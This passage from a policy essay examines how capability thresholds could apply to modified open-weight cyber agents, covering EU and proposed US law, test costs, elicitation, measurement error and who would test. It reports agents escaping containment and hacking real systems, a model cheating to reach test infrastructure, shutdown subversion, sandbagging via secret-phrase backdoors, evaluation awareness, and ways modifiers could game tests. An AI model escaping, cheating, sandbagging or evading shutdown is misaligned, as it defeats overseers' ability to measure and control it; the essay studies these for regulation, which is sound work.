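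The level this definition sets rises as the best models improve. An open model that equalled the best models of early 2025 might have met the definition then, but it would not now. Its users can still do as much damage with it, except where defences have improved. The definition suits a regulator that wants to supervise the few most advanced developers, but a modifier working from an older or smaller model could make a dangerous specialised model that falls well below the required level.

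The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic-risk model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's independent scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to the high-impact level, considering the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's number of parameters, training data and compute, types of input and output, and reach. The criteria for evaluating capabilities include autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks, and the tools the model can access. The Act sets no minimum score for autonomy, so the Commission has to weigh it with the other criteria.

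Designation could cover an agent made with too little compute to trigger the presumption. It would also make clear to the provider that the duties apply. But the Commission must first learn of the model and reach a decision, and by then people may have copied the weights of an open derivative. Some of the criteria also fit downloads badly. For example, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users, but people who download a model from a hub and run it themselves don't have to register with its maker.

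A modifier would also have to count as the provider of a new general-purpose model for the duties to apply to it. Designation doesn't resolve the earlier difficulties with significant changes and narrow attack agents.

### The proposed US ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban some AI systems based on their capabilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

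The words about modification make a developer answerable for abilities that its model doesn't yet have, if someone else could easily add them. A company planning to publish weights would therefore need to estimate what modifiers could achieve, much as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. The summary doesn't define "easily", and a university laboratory could easily do a few thousand dollars' worth of training, while most individuals could not.

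The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Common Dreams reports that the prohibited abilities include subverting shutdown commands. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the bill would apply to existing AI systems.

That criticism is strong if a trait counts no matter how reliably a system displays it or what protections surround it. DeepSWE, like any agent with a command line, could in principle disable a badly protected shutdown script. A narrower rule might apply only if the agent defeats a specified set of protections without being told to. Supporters could reply that warning signs are useless if the law waits until they become reliable abilities. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped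 containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

A mistake about the level would also have more serious consequences under this bill than under OpenAI's framework. A harmless coding agent would need more safeguards if it were wrongly classified as High under the framework, but it would be illegal if it were wrongly classified as having a precursor trait under the bill. The bill has not become law.

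### When the base model is already over the line

Suppose a law imposed duties on the maker of any model with a cyber time horizon of at least eight hours, and someone published an open-weight model with a horizon of ten hours. Everyone who modified that model would meet the trigger, including a hobbyist who compressed it to fit on a laptop or a charity that taught it Welsh. As open models improved, the law would eventually cover nearly all fine-tuning.

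One answer is to apply duties only when the modifier takes the model across the line. Another is to require both a level and an increase. With an increase of at least half, the second rule would be:

h(modified) ≥ 8 hours, and h(modified) ≥ 1.5 × h(original)

The following invented cases show how the rules differ.

| Modification | Horizon before and after | Level only | Crossing the line | Level and increase |
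|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing a strong model | 10 to 9 hours | Duties | None | None |
| Security training on a strong model | 10 to 20 hours | Duties | None | Duties |
| Security training on a middling model | 5 to 10 hours | Duties | Duties | Duties |
| Small improvement just below the line | 7.5 to 8.5 hours | Duties | Duties | None |
| Security training on a weak model | 1 to 4 hours | None | None | None |

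The crossing rule exempts the person who doubles the ability of an already dangerous model, which is probably the most serious case in the table. A rule requiring both a minimum level and a substantial increase covers that person and exempts the hobbyist. It misses the model that moves from 7.5 to 8.5 hours, even though nobody may have assessed its risks at the new level. A legislature could combine the two rules, applying duties either when a model crossed the eight-hour line or when a modifier substantially improved one already above it. Ordinary measurement error would then leave results close to eight hours open to dispute.

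Measuring an increase in ability also doesn't show whether safeguards have changed. OpenAI tests versions of a model that almost never refuse, so that the score reflects what an attacker could get out of it. If the original and modified models are both tested this way, removing the original's refusals produces no increase. The law would need a separate condition to cover that removal, like the one Williams and colleagues propose for deliberate changes to safeguards.

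The increase condition could arguably be left out. A developer who publishes a model above the capability threshold creates a risk that each copy extends, and a level-only trigger is simple to apply once the original has a published rating, because the modifier only needs to look it up. This might be acceptable if the duty were registration, but it would be hard to justify requiring a full set of attack tests from someone who had fine-tuned the model on Welsh.

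### Absolute and relative levels

An absolute level is closely tied to harm, because an agent that can break into hospital networks puts patients at risk whether or not a better agent exists. OpenAI's levels are not entirely absolute, however, because they refer to "hardened" targets. As defenders find and repair more flaws, a model needs more skill to reach the same level.

A level tied to the frontier, like the EU's, keeps the number of covered models small without regular amendments, but a model can stop being covered merely because others have improved. That may be reasonable for duties meant to reveal new dangers early, since those dangers are likely to appear first in the most advanced models. It makes less sense when the duty is meant to keep a known attack tool away from criminals.

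A third possibility is to compare the modified model with what anyone can already get, because releasing an ability that is already freely available adds little risk. SecurityBrief UK describes a draft scale on which Anthropic rates techniques for getting past a model's cyber safeguards. It uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A model that found the flaw before its public disclosure would have greatly helped attackers, but finding it now adds nothing because ordinary scanners can do the same. METR's template applies similar reasoning to theft, requiring strong protection of the weights only for models at least as capable as some model whose weights are already public.

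Using this comparison as a trigger could let each release raise the threshold for the next. If duties began only at 1.5 times the horizon of the best free model, a modifier could publish a model at 1.4 times that horizon without taking on any duties, and that model would become the new baseline. Five such releases in a row would multiply the horizon by more than five. A single publisher who was careless or outside the law's reach could also raise the threshold for everyone else.

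OpenAI faces the same problem when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Its framework allows it to reduce its safeguards in response, but only if it confirms the rival's release, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. A law could require an authority to meet similar conditions before raising the free baseline.

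The companies also use dated baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and its help with research to the productivity of OpenAI's staff in 2024. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. A dated baseline accounts for the fact that free models have made attacks easier, but it doesn't change with each new release. It becomes harder to test against over time because fewer people work without newer tools, and testers may have to recreate the old conditions.

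The best trigger for modifiers depends on the duty. An absolute capability level or a baseline fixed at a given date is a sounder basis for deciding whether dangerous weights can be published. A comparison with freely available models could then exempt modifiers who added nothing important, provided that their models did not automatically raise the baseline.

### How quickly a fixed test ages

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). New York's RAISE Act took longer than three months to go from the legislature's vote to the governor's signature. Scores on mathematics tests have also risen quickly. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. Fourteen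 months later, Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

A trigger set at 60% on a benchmark still works when models start scoring 100%, but it then covers a great many models, and the legislature has to decide whether it still wants to cover them all. Saturation defeats a rule that requires an increase in the score, because a model that begins at 98% has almost no room to improve on the test, however much better it gets at attacking real systems. Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but testers must keep finding longer tasks and paying experts to complete them.

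Contamination is a separate problem, because solutions to public exercises spread online and end up in training data. A modifier might exceed the level through no fault of its own because its model had memorised answers. OpenAI's fresh set of V8 flaws shows how much work it takes to check for this. If a regulator keeps its tests secret to prevent contamination, modifiers can't run them themselves before publishing.

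A capability threshold described in words lasts longer than one set by a test score. OpenAI used the same definition of its Critical cyber level in both April 2025 and September 2026, but replaced the tests behind it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called that level "extremely high". A model reached it less than 17 months after the 2025 version appeared. The commentary also found the High level vague and warned that AI might greatly help human attackers before it automated their work.

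Vague levels are hard to apply even for the companies that write them. Anthropic (2026) said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automated research, but that ruling out that level of capability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it liked. It had therefore committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

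A regulator could borrow that idea and define its level by a named open-weight model. Duties would start when a modified model clearly outperformed the reference model on the regulator's current cyber tests. When a test became saturated or contaminated, the regulator could run the same reference weights on a new test, and the legal level would stay roughly where it was. Choosing the reference model would be a policy decision, which the regulator could revisit in the annual review that Anthropic recommends for its own proposed thresholds. A small modifier could download the reference model and compare its own model with it on public exercises, though it would still have to elicit the full capability of both.

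## What it takes to measure a modified agent

A capability trigger works only if someone can measure the modified model, and for a small modification the measurement can cost more than the fine-tuning did. The score also depends on the tester's choices, such as how long the agent may work on each task. A regulator that sets a capability threshold therefore has to specify a test procedure as well as a number.

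### An evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a two-person team has trained a 32-billion-parameter open model on hacking exercises, and the law applies to any agent that solves at least half of a set of cyber tasks.

The team first needs tasks. Public capture-the-flag challenges are free, and many come with answers and a ready-made container. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* shows how much one person can measure with such material. It uses METR's method to estimate time horizons for many models on five cyber benchmarks, whose tasks would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours.

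Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, moved away from such puzzles partly because they seldom include the monitoring that defenders use. AISI now builds its own simulated networks, or cyber ranges, but few small teams could design one with the multiple operating systems, realistic layout and defensive software that AISI's ranges have.

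The agent then needs a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* defines as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. Small teams often skip this step or do it badly. *SandboxEval* (2025), a set of checks for sandboxes, describes people running untrusted code on personal laptops with few or no protections. It also cites an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers, a common lightweight form of isolation, ran with elevated privileges.

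Professional testers also make mistakes when they test agents. In July 2026, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models and gave the agents internet access, as a real attacker would have. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly offline test to the internet.

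AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and took about two months to resume most of its work. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), several teams, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how they design tests. A 32-billion-parameter model is less likely to do this sort of damage. Our two-person team could reduce the risk further by keeping the test offline, but the result would be less realistic.

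The team should next choose the agent's tools, starting with the scaffold it used in training, because the model has learned to work with it. A regulator may also want a standard scaffold so that it can compare models. Either scaffold can break, and Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) warn in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that these failures can be silent, which makes an agent look weaker than it is.

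The team also sets a budget of tokens, steps or attempts for each task, then runs the test. Grading is easy when the agent has to find a hidden string, and harder when an attack on a cyber range only partly succeeds.

Someone then has to read the transcripts, because a score alone doesn't show how the agent earned it. AISI once gave a model a cyber task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's test infrastructure. A zero on that task didn't measure the model's skill at the intended one. Reading every transcript by hand is impractical, so testers use another AI model to find suspicious passages, but that model can miss some. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, left out a set that contained its fourth incident, and the company later scanned 481 million.

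Testers need a final comparison with people only if the law expresses its threshold in human working time. Three experts each attempting 40 eight-hour tasks would need up to 960 hours, which would cost up to $96,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Testers can reuse the results for every later model, so a regulator could pay for them once.

| Step | Could a two-person team do it? |
|---|---|
| Choose tasks | Yes, with public puzzles; realistic networks need specialist designers, and secret tasks need the owner's permission |
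| Build a secure environment | Usually, for a small model kept offline; much harder with internet access |
| Supply tools | Yes |
| Set a budget | Yes, if it can afford one large enough |
| Run and grade | Yes, when a program can check the answer |
| Inspect transcripts | Partly; doubtful cases need someone who knows security |
| Compare with people | Only with completion times that someone else has collected |

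### What the test costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and colleagues built to compare agents on equal terms, is the best public record of ordinary testing costs. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. Setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week before they had a common system, but now takes hours.

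Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, puts the median cost of testing one agent across most of these benchmarks at roughly $800. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the cost ranged from $0.08 per task with a cheap model to $32 with an expensive one.

HAL has no cybersecurity benchmark, and its runs were short, averaging about 115,000 tokens. Serious cyber testing takes far more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At $10 a run, one attempt at each of 40 tasks costs $400. For 400 tasks, one attempt at each costs $4,000 and five attempts at each cost $20,000. If a rule depends on improvement over the original model, these costs double unless someone has already tested that model in the same way.

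The table compares the $4,000 test with four of the training runs described earlier. Except for Shen and colleagues' run, whose cost they reported, the training costs assume $4.50 per hour for an H100, the rate implied by the eight-hour, $36 budget in Wei and colleagues' study. They leave out failed experiments and the cost of generating any teacher's trajectories.

| Training run | Cost of training | Cost of a 400-task test relative to training |
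|---|---|---|
| *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* | At most $19 | At least 200 times as much |
| Zhuo and colleagues | At most $375 | At least 10 times as much |
| Shen and colleagues | About $2,000 | Twice as much |
| DeepSWE | At most $41,000 | About a tenth as much |

The $10 average comes from frontier models, and a small open model may be cheaper to run. But the comparison looks similar in FLOP. Processing 50 million tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes up to 2 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁷) = 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less if the software reuses earlier calculations. If all 400 runs reached the limit, they would take up to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about ten times as much as Zhuo and colleagues used for training.

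The cheapest security training is therefore the most expensive to test in relative terms.

### How the result depends on elicitation

The token limit has a large effect on cyber scores. In AISI's tests, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million, a gain of between five and six points per doubling. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

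A low token limit affects results most on longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the compute an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. One AISI cyber range would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

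Time horizons therefore depend on the token budget. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to 14. A law with an eight-hour threshold at that success rate would cover such a model only if it were tested with the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. In an earlier account of the test suite, AISI said the longest task took 12 hours and reported that two models already succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks.

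Small derivative models probably gain less from very large token budgets. AISI found that newer frontier models made better use of extra tokens than older ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that smaller models benefit more on easy tasks and larger ones on hard tasks. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth as much compute needs roughly 25 times as much compute at run time to do equally well. An attacker with a small model could buy some of that extra compute, but the gains level off.

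A tester can check whether the success rate has levelled off by doubling the budget on a sample of tasks. If this produces hardly any new successes, the limit is probably high enough. If the success rate is still rising, the score is a lower bound. AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets" on this principle. Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on the first of these studies, suggests also tracking cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. This figure falls as agents get enough time to finish, then rises once the extra time goes mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong.

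Using more compute doesn't always improve an agent's results. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model think for longer, reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons. If an agent had an independent 42% chance of solving each task on every attempt, 16 attempts would solve practically all of them, but DeepSWE reached only 59% with 16 attempts. Agents fail some tasks every time, and the software that picks the best attempt can choose wrongly.

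The choice of scaffold is harder to correct for. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks to find out whether they would rank models in the same order under different conditions. Their measure of reliability for a single benchmark is:

R = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model, task)/n + V(model, scaffold)/a + V(rest)/(n × a)]

V(model) is the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. V(model, task) is the variation that arises because some models do unusually well on certain tasks, and V(model, scaffold) is the variation that arises because some models suit certain scaffolds. V(rest) is the remaining variation, n is the number of tasks, and a is the number of scaffolds. R would be 1 if the ranking were perfectly reliable.

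Adding tasks shrinks every source of error except the scaffold term, V(model, scaffold). If that term were as large as V(model), the reliability of a test with one scaffold could not exceed 0.5, even with infinitely many tasks. With four scaffolds, the ceiling would be 0.8. In the real data, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and unlimited similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a fixed scaffold, had a reliability of 0.94 or above.

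A modifier can reliably measure the agent it built and still not know how its weights would perform in someone else's scaffold. Testing the complete system makes sense for a product like Cursor's, which customers use only inside the company's editor. An open-weight derivative needs tests with several scaffolds because anyone can put the weights into a better one.

### Random error near the threshold

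Even with a fixed procedure, a score varies from one set of tasks to the next. If a model has a true success rate of p and the test has n independent tasks, the typical size of the error is:

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n]

For a model with a true success rate of 45%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 40 tasks and 2.5 points with 400. The table gives the probability that a model scores at least 50%.

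| True success rate | With 40 tasks | With 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 40% | 13% | Practically zero |
| 45% | 32% | 2.5% |
| 55% | 79% | 98% |

A model with a true success rate of 45% would reach the threshold about a third of the time on a 40-task test. The opposite mistake matters more for safety. A model with a true rate of 55% would score below the threshold about a fifth of the time with 40 tasks and about 2% of the time with 400.

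A modifier could exploit this by taking three short tests with different tasks and reporting only the lowest score. A 55% model would then have about an even chance of appearing to fall below the threshold. The law would need either to require modifiers to report every run or to allow only one official attempt.

Repeating the same 40 tasks gives a more accurate success rate for those tasks, but they may happen to suit the model. If the threshold is supposed to represent cyber ability in general, the test needs new tasks rather than more repetitions, and good cyber tasks are expensive to design.

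Rules based on improvement have an additional problem, because the original model's score is uncertain too. When both models score near 50% on separate sets of 40 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points. A measured rise of 12 points would be hard to defend in a legal dispute, although testing both models on the same tasks reduces the error somewhat.

A legislature has to decide whether it would rather cover too many models or too few. It could apply duties when the score is at least 50%, when the score plus a margin of error reaches 50%, or only when the score minus that margin does. The second rule catches more of the dangerous models and gives modifiers a reason to pay for longer tests, since a larger sample narrows the margin, while the third gives them a reason to test as little as possible.

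### Contamination, sandbagging and awareness of tests

A model may have seen the answers in training, but agents can also look them up. Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching Hugging Face for the benchmark instead of solving the task, and discarded the results of one scaffold because it leaked data. The tests may also be faulty. Ndzomga cites a review that found seven of ten popular agent benchmarks could be passed without the intended skill or gave credit for incorrect work.

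Contamination is a serious concern for small security models because their training exercises often come from the same public competitions as the tests. It inflates scores, which helps a developer on a leaderboard but creates legal duties under a capability trigger, so an honest modifier has good reason to find the overlapping tasks and remove them. A dishonest one might blame contamination for a high score that reflects real capability. An authority could settle the matter by testing the model on a few dozen challenges published after its training.

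An artificially low score is more worrying, and a model can produce one by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. This reflects uncertainty about frontier models and is not a measurement of how often they hide capabilities.

With a small derivative, the modifier is the more likely source of deception. It could train the model to fail at security tasks unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. This would be pointless for a modifier that wanted the public to use the model's hacking skills, but it might suit one that planned to share the phrase privately. An authority that had the weights could check for this by training the model briefly on solved tasks and seeing whether its score jumped. A simpler trick is for the modifier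 to test the model with a bad scaffold and a low token limit, which requires no technical skill and is easy to explain as saving money.

Some models also suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations examine what a model chooses to do rather than the capabilities that a capability trigger depends on.

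An agent that notices it is being tested may still produce the same result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit linked this awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that the company gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

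These figures are weak evidence about a 32-billion-parameter coding agent. It was trained on test-like tasks and rewarded for solving them, so if it recognised another test, it would probably try its usual methods. Test recognition would be a greater concern for a regulator that wanted to know whether the agent would misbehave when unsupervised. In a test of cyber skill, too few tasks and too little elicitation are much more likely than test recognition to spoil the result, and an inspector can check for both by reading the test's settings.

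### Cheaper ways to test

A regulator could give every modifier a short screening test and require the full test only for those whose models come close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on the full test, and the screening test has 40 tasks. Any model that solves at least 14 of them, or 35%, goes on to the full test. A model with a true success rate of 50% would wrongly miss the full test about 2% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 20% would take it unnecessarily about as often.

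At $10 a run, giving 100 modifiers the 400-task test would cost $400,000. Screening all of them on 40 tasks each would cost $40,000, and giving ten of them the full test would cost another $40,000. The screen has to save money by using fewer tasks, not a smaller token budget per task. In AISI's example, a model that could reach 30% with a large token budget scored 5% with a small one, so a screen with a low token limit could miss a model that a full test would catch.

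For the short test, Ndzomga recommends tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and still ranked agents in nearly the right order. Using only the hardest tasks worked worst, because when an agent fails every task, its score doesn't show how close it was to succeeding. A screening test of only expert-level attacks would have the same flaw for most small derivatives.

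Ndzomga also found that short tests predict absolute scores much less accurately than they predict rankings, especially with an unfamiliar scaffold, and advises against using them for claims about absolute capability. They are therefore suitable for screening but not for deciding whether a model has reached a fixed legal threshold. They work better when a named reference model sets the threshold, because the tester can compare both models on the same tasks with the same scaffold. Before using a short test, someone must run five to ten agents on the full set of tasks to find out how hard each one is.

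Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks helps when a trigger is based on general autonomy. Hardy and colleagues estimate that taking the same number of tasks from nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of rankings from 0.44 to 0.75. They put the possible cost saving at up to 83%. A cyber trigger would benefit less, because most of those benchmarks are unrelated to security.

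Reusing the original developer's results would halve the cost of complying with a rule based on improvement, but at present the scores are seldom comparable. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work had tested four or more of their models with the same scaffold on only two of their nine benchmarks. They also found that hosting services sometimes supply a compressed version of a model under the same name. For its results to be useful to modifiers, an original developer would have to publish its scaffold, token limit and result on every task, along with the exact version of the weights it tested.

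Shared public test suites mainly save staff time. AISI has released parts of its testing software in an *Engineering Playbook* and offers Transect, an open-source tool for reading agents' transcripts. The international network of state AI institutes completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). To limit contamination, a regulator could use public tasks for screening and keep the tasks for full tests secret.

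Some modifications need no test, such as the changes of file format or hardware that Pacchiardi and colleagues disregard. Exempting other changes, such as training on data with no security material, relies on a prediction that the modified model will stay below the threshold, which could be wrong. An authority could check this by testing a random sample of exempt models. If none of 60 reached the threshold, the authority could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all exempt models would. With the 40-task test, the check would cost about $24,000, slightly more than the cost of five attempts at every task in one full test.

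## Who would test modified open models

The modifier, the original developer, a government body, an independent evaluator or a model hub could do the testing that a capability trigger requires. The table gives rough ratings of each for an open derivative such as DeepSWE-Preview.

| Tester | Access | Skill in cyber testing | Independence | Capacity | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier | Weights, training data and scaffold, before release | Usually low | None | Its own models, if it can pay | Decides whether to publish |
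| Original developer | The base model and its training records | High at the largest companies | Low | A few models, tested in depth | Licence terms only |
| Government body | Any public weights | High at the UK and US institutes | High | A handful of open models a year | EU only, over providers |
| Independent evaluator | Any public weights | High at a few firms | Depends on who pays | Small | None |
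| Model hub | Every file that users upload | Little so far | Mixed | Large, for automatic checks | Can refuse or remove a file |

### Modifiers

Modifiers already test their models, but mostly on the skill they set out to improve. Agentica published software engineering scores for DeepSWE in July 2025 but had no evidence about its use in cyberattacks. Zhuo and colleagues reported results on three security benchmarks because they were training for security. A law could require both to run a cyber test. Only the modifier is certain to have the finished weights before anyone can download them, so its test can still stop a release.

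Besides lacking security skills and having a stake in the result, a modifier may not know enough about the original model, as Williams and colleagues point out. Someone who downloads Qwen3-32B gets the weights but not Alibaba's training data, so can't easily tell whether a high test score comes from memorised answers. An authority could address the conflict of interest by requiring modifiers to keep full logs and repeating some of the tests itself. Repeating tests on an open derivative is fairly simple if the modifier also hands over its scaffold and settings.

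### Original developers and worst-case tests

A worst-case testing duty would require a company to fine-tune its own open model as a determined modifier might, and test the result before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this voluntarily for gpt-oss in August 2025 and found almost no gain in cyberattack skill.

Such tests are still far from normal practice. In June 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) said this was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI also noted that Z.ai had reported no results on cyber benchmarks, even for the unmodified model.

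The law would have to define the worst case by specifying at least the hypothetical modifier's budget, training data, tools and number of attempts. Otherwise, a developer that wanted a reassuring result could choose poor training data, and the model's weak results would look much like a real lack of ability. A regulator could supply the training exercises or have an outside team do the fine-tuning on the developer's premises.

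One expensive test by the original developer could make many smaller ones unnecessary. At $4,000 for a 400-task test, testing 1,000 derivatives separately would cost $4 million. If the original developer spent $2 million on worst-case training and testing, the total cost would be lower once the model had more than 500 derivatives, and small teams would pay none of it. This assumes that the developer's test is good enough to replace the others. Williams and colleagues warn that a law aimed only at original developers could leave a regulator unable to intervene when those developers' precautions fail.

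### The EU's AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including through its own tests. Article 92 allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to evaluate a model to check whether its provider has met its duties, if the information the provider has supplied is insufficient. The office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate its risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out these evaluations.

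*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code and access to the servers that host the model, up to the full access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't watch the test. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the Commission can then require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

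These powers are strongest against a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The AI Office can download an open derivative's weights like anyone else, but it may still need the modifier's scaffold, training data and unpublished test results. It can demand these only from a provider, and a derivative made below the one-third compute threshold normally doesn't have one.

The same gap affects emergency action. Under its July regulation, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. But it must first find that someone appears to have broken the Act, and a modifier with no duties under the Act's model rules can't have broken those rules.

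So far, the AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and to build the capacity to check providers' claims about their compute and test results. The newsletter appeared on 24 November, nearly four months after the powers took effect.

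Staffing limits what the office could take on. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it had 145 employees in July, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. One campaigner Soares interviewed wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is a sensible use of so few people, but it leaves out nearly every modifier.

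### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI have done most of the published government testing of open models. Neither needs legal power to test a model whose weights are public.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which the institute picked as likely leaders among open models. Each model had five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institute also tested the models on simulated network attacks, including one with 32 steps and about 20 machines. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before it. The institute didn't try any special elicitation, which it says probably made the open models look slightly weaker than they are.

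CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 reached a similar result, finding that its cyber ability matched that of a closed model released in February. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its users, then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that nothing had gone wrong. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits.

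The two institutes also work together. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, about a week before the announced release date for the model's weights. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. When a company offers a model through its own service before publishing the weights, outsiders have a short time to test it and raise an alarm, but they can't fine-tune it during that time unless the company lets them.

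CAISI couldn't force a company to wait. Its role is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate American and foreign systems, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page's title is the centre's new name, which matches a September 2026 executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

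The open models in these published evaluations are all original releases. CAISI states that it did not test versions with their built-in safeguards removed, although it warns that people can remove them. The institutes may have tested modified models privately, but they have not published results for any made by outsiders. Their scores therefore show what an open model can do at release, before anyone else modifies it.

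Institutes face no technical obstacle to going further. In 2025, Zhuo and colleagues tested another team's derivative for security skills. An institute could do the same with a popular derivative, or it could fine-tune the base model and publish the results. Fine-tuning the base model would provide a public worst-case test of a model whose developer had not done one.

### Independent evaluators

Private firms also test open models. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The tests ranged from small technical tasks to open-ended searches for flaws in real software. The model was again an unmodified release.

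A firm like this has the skills most modifiers lack, and a law could let modifiers hire one, but few such firms exist. Christoph describes the pool of outsiders qualified to assess the most advanced models as even smaller than the AI Office's own small unit. A 32-billion-parameter derivative is easier to test than those models, so more firms could probably do it. But few modifiers could afford professional rates to test a model that cost $2,000 to train.

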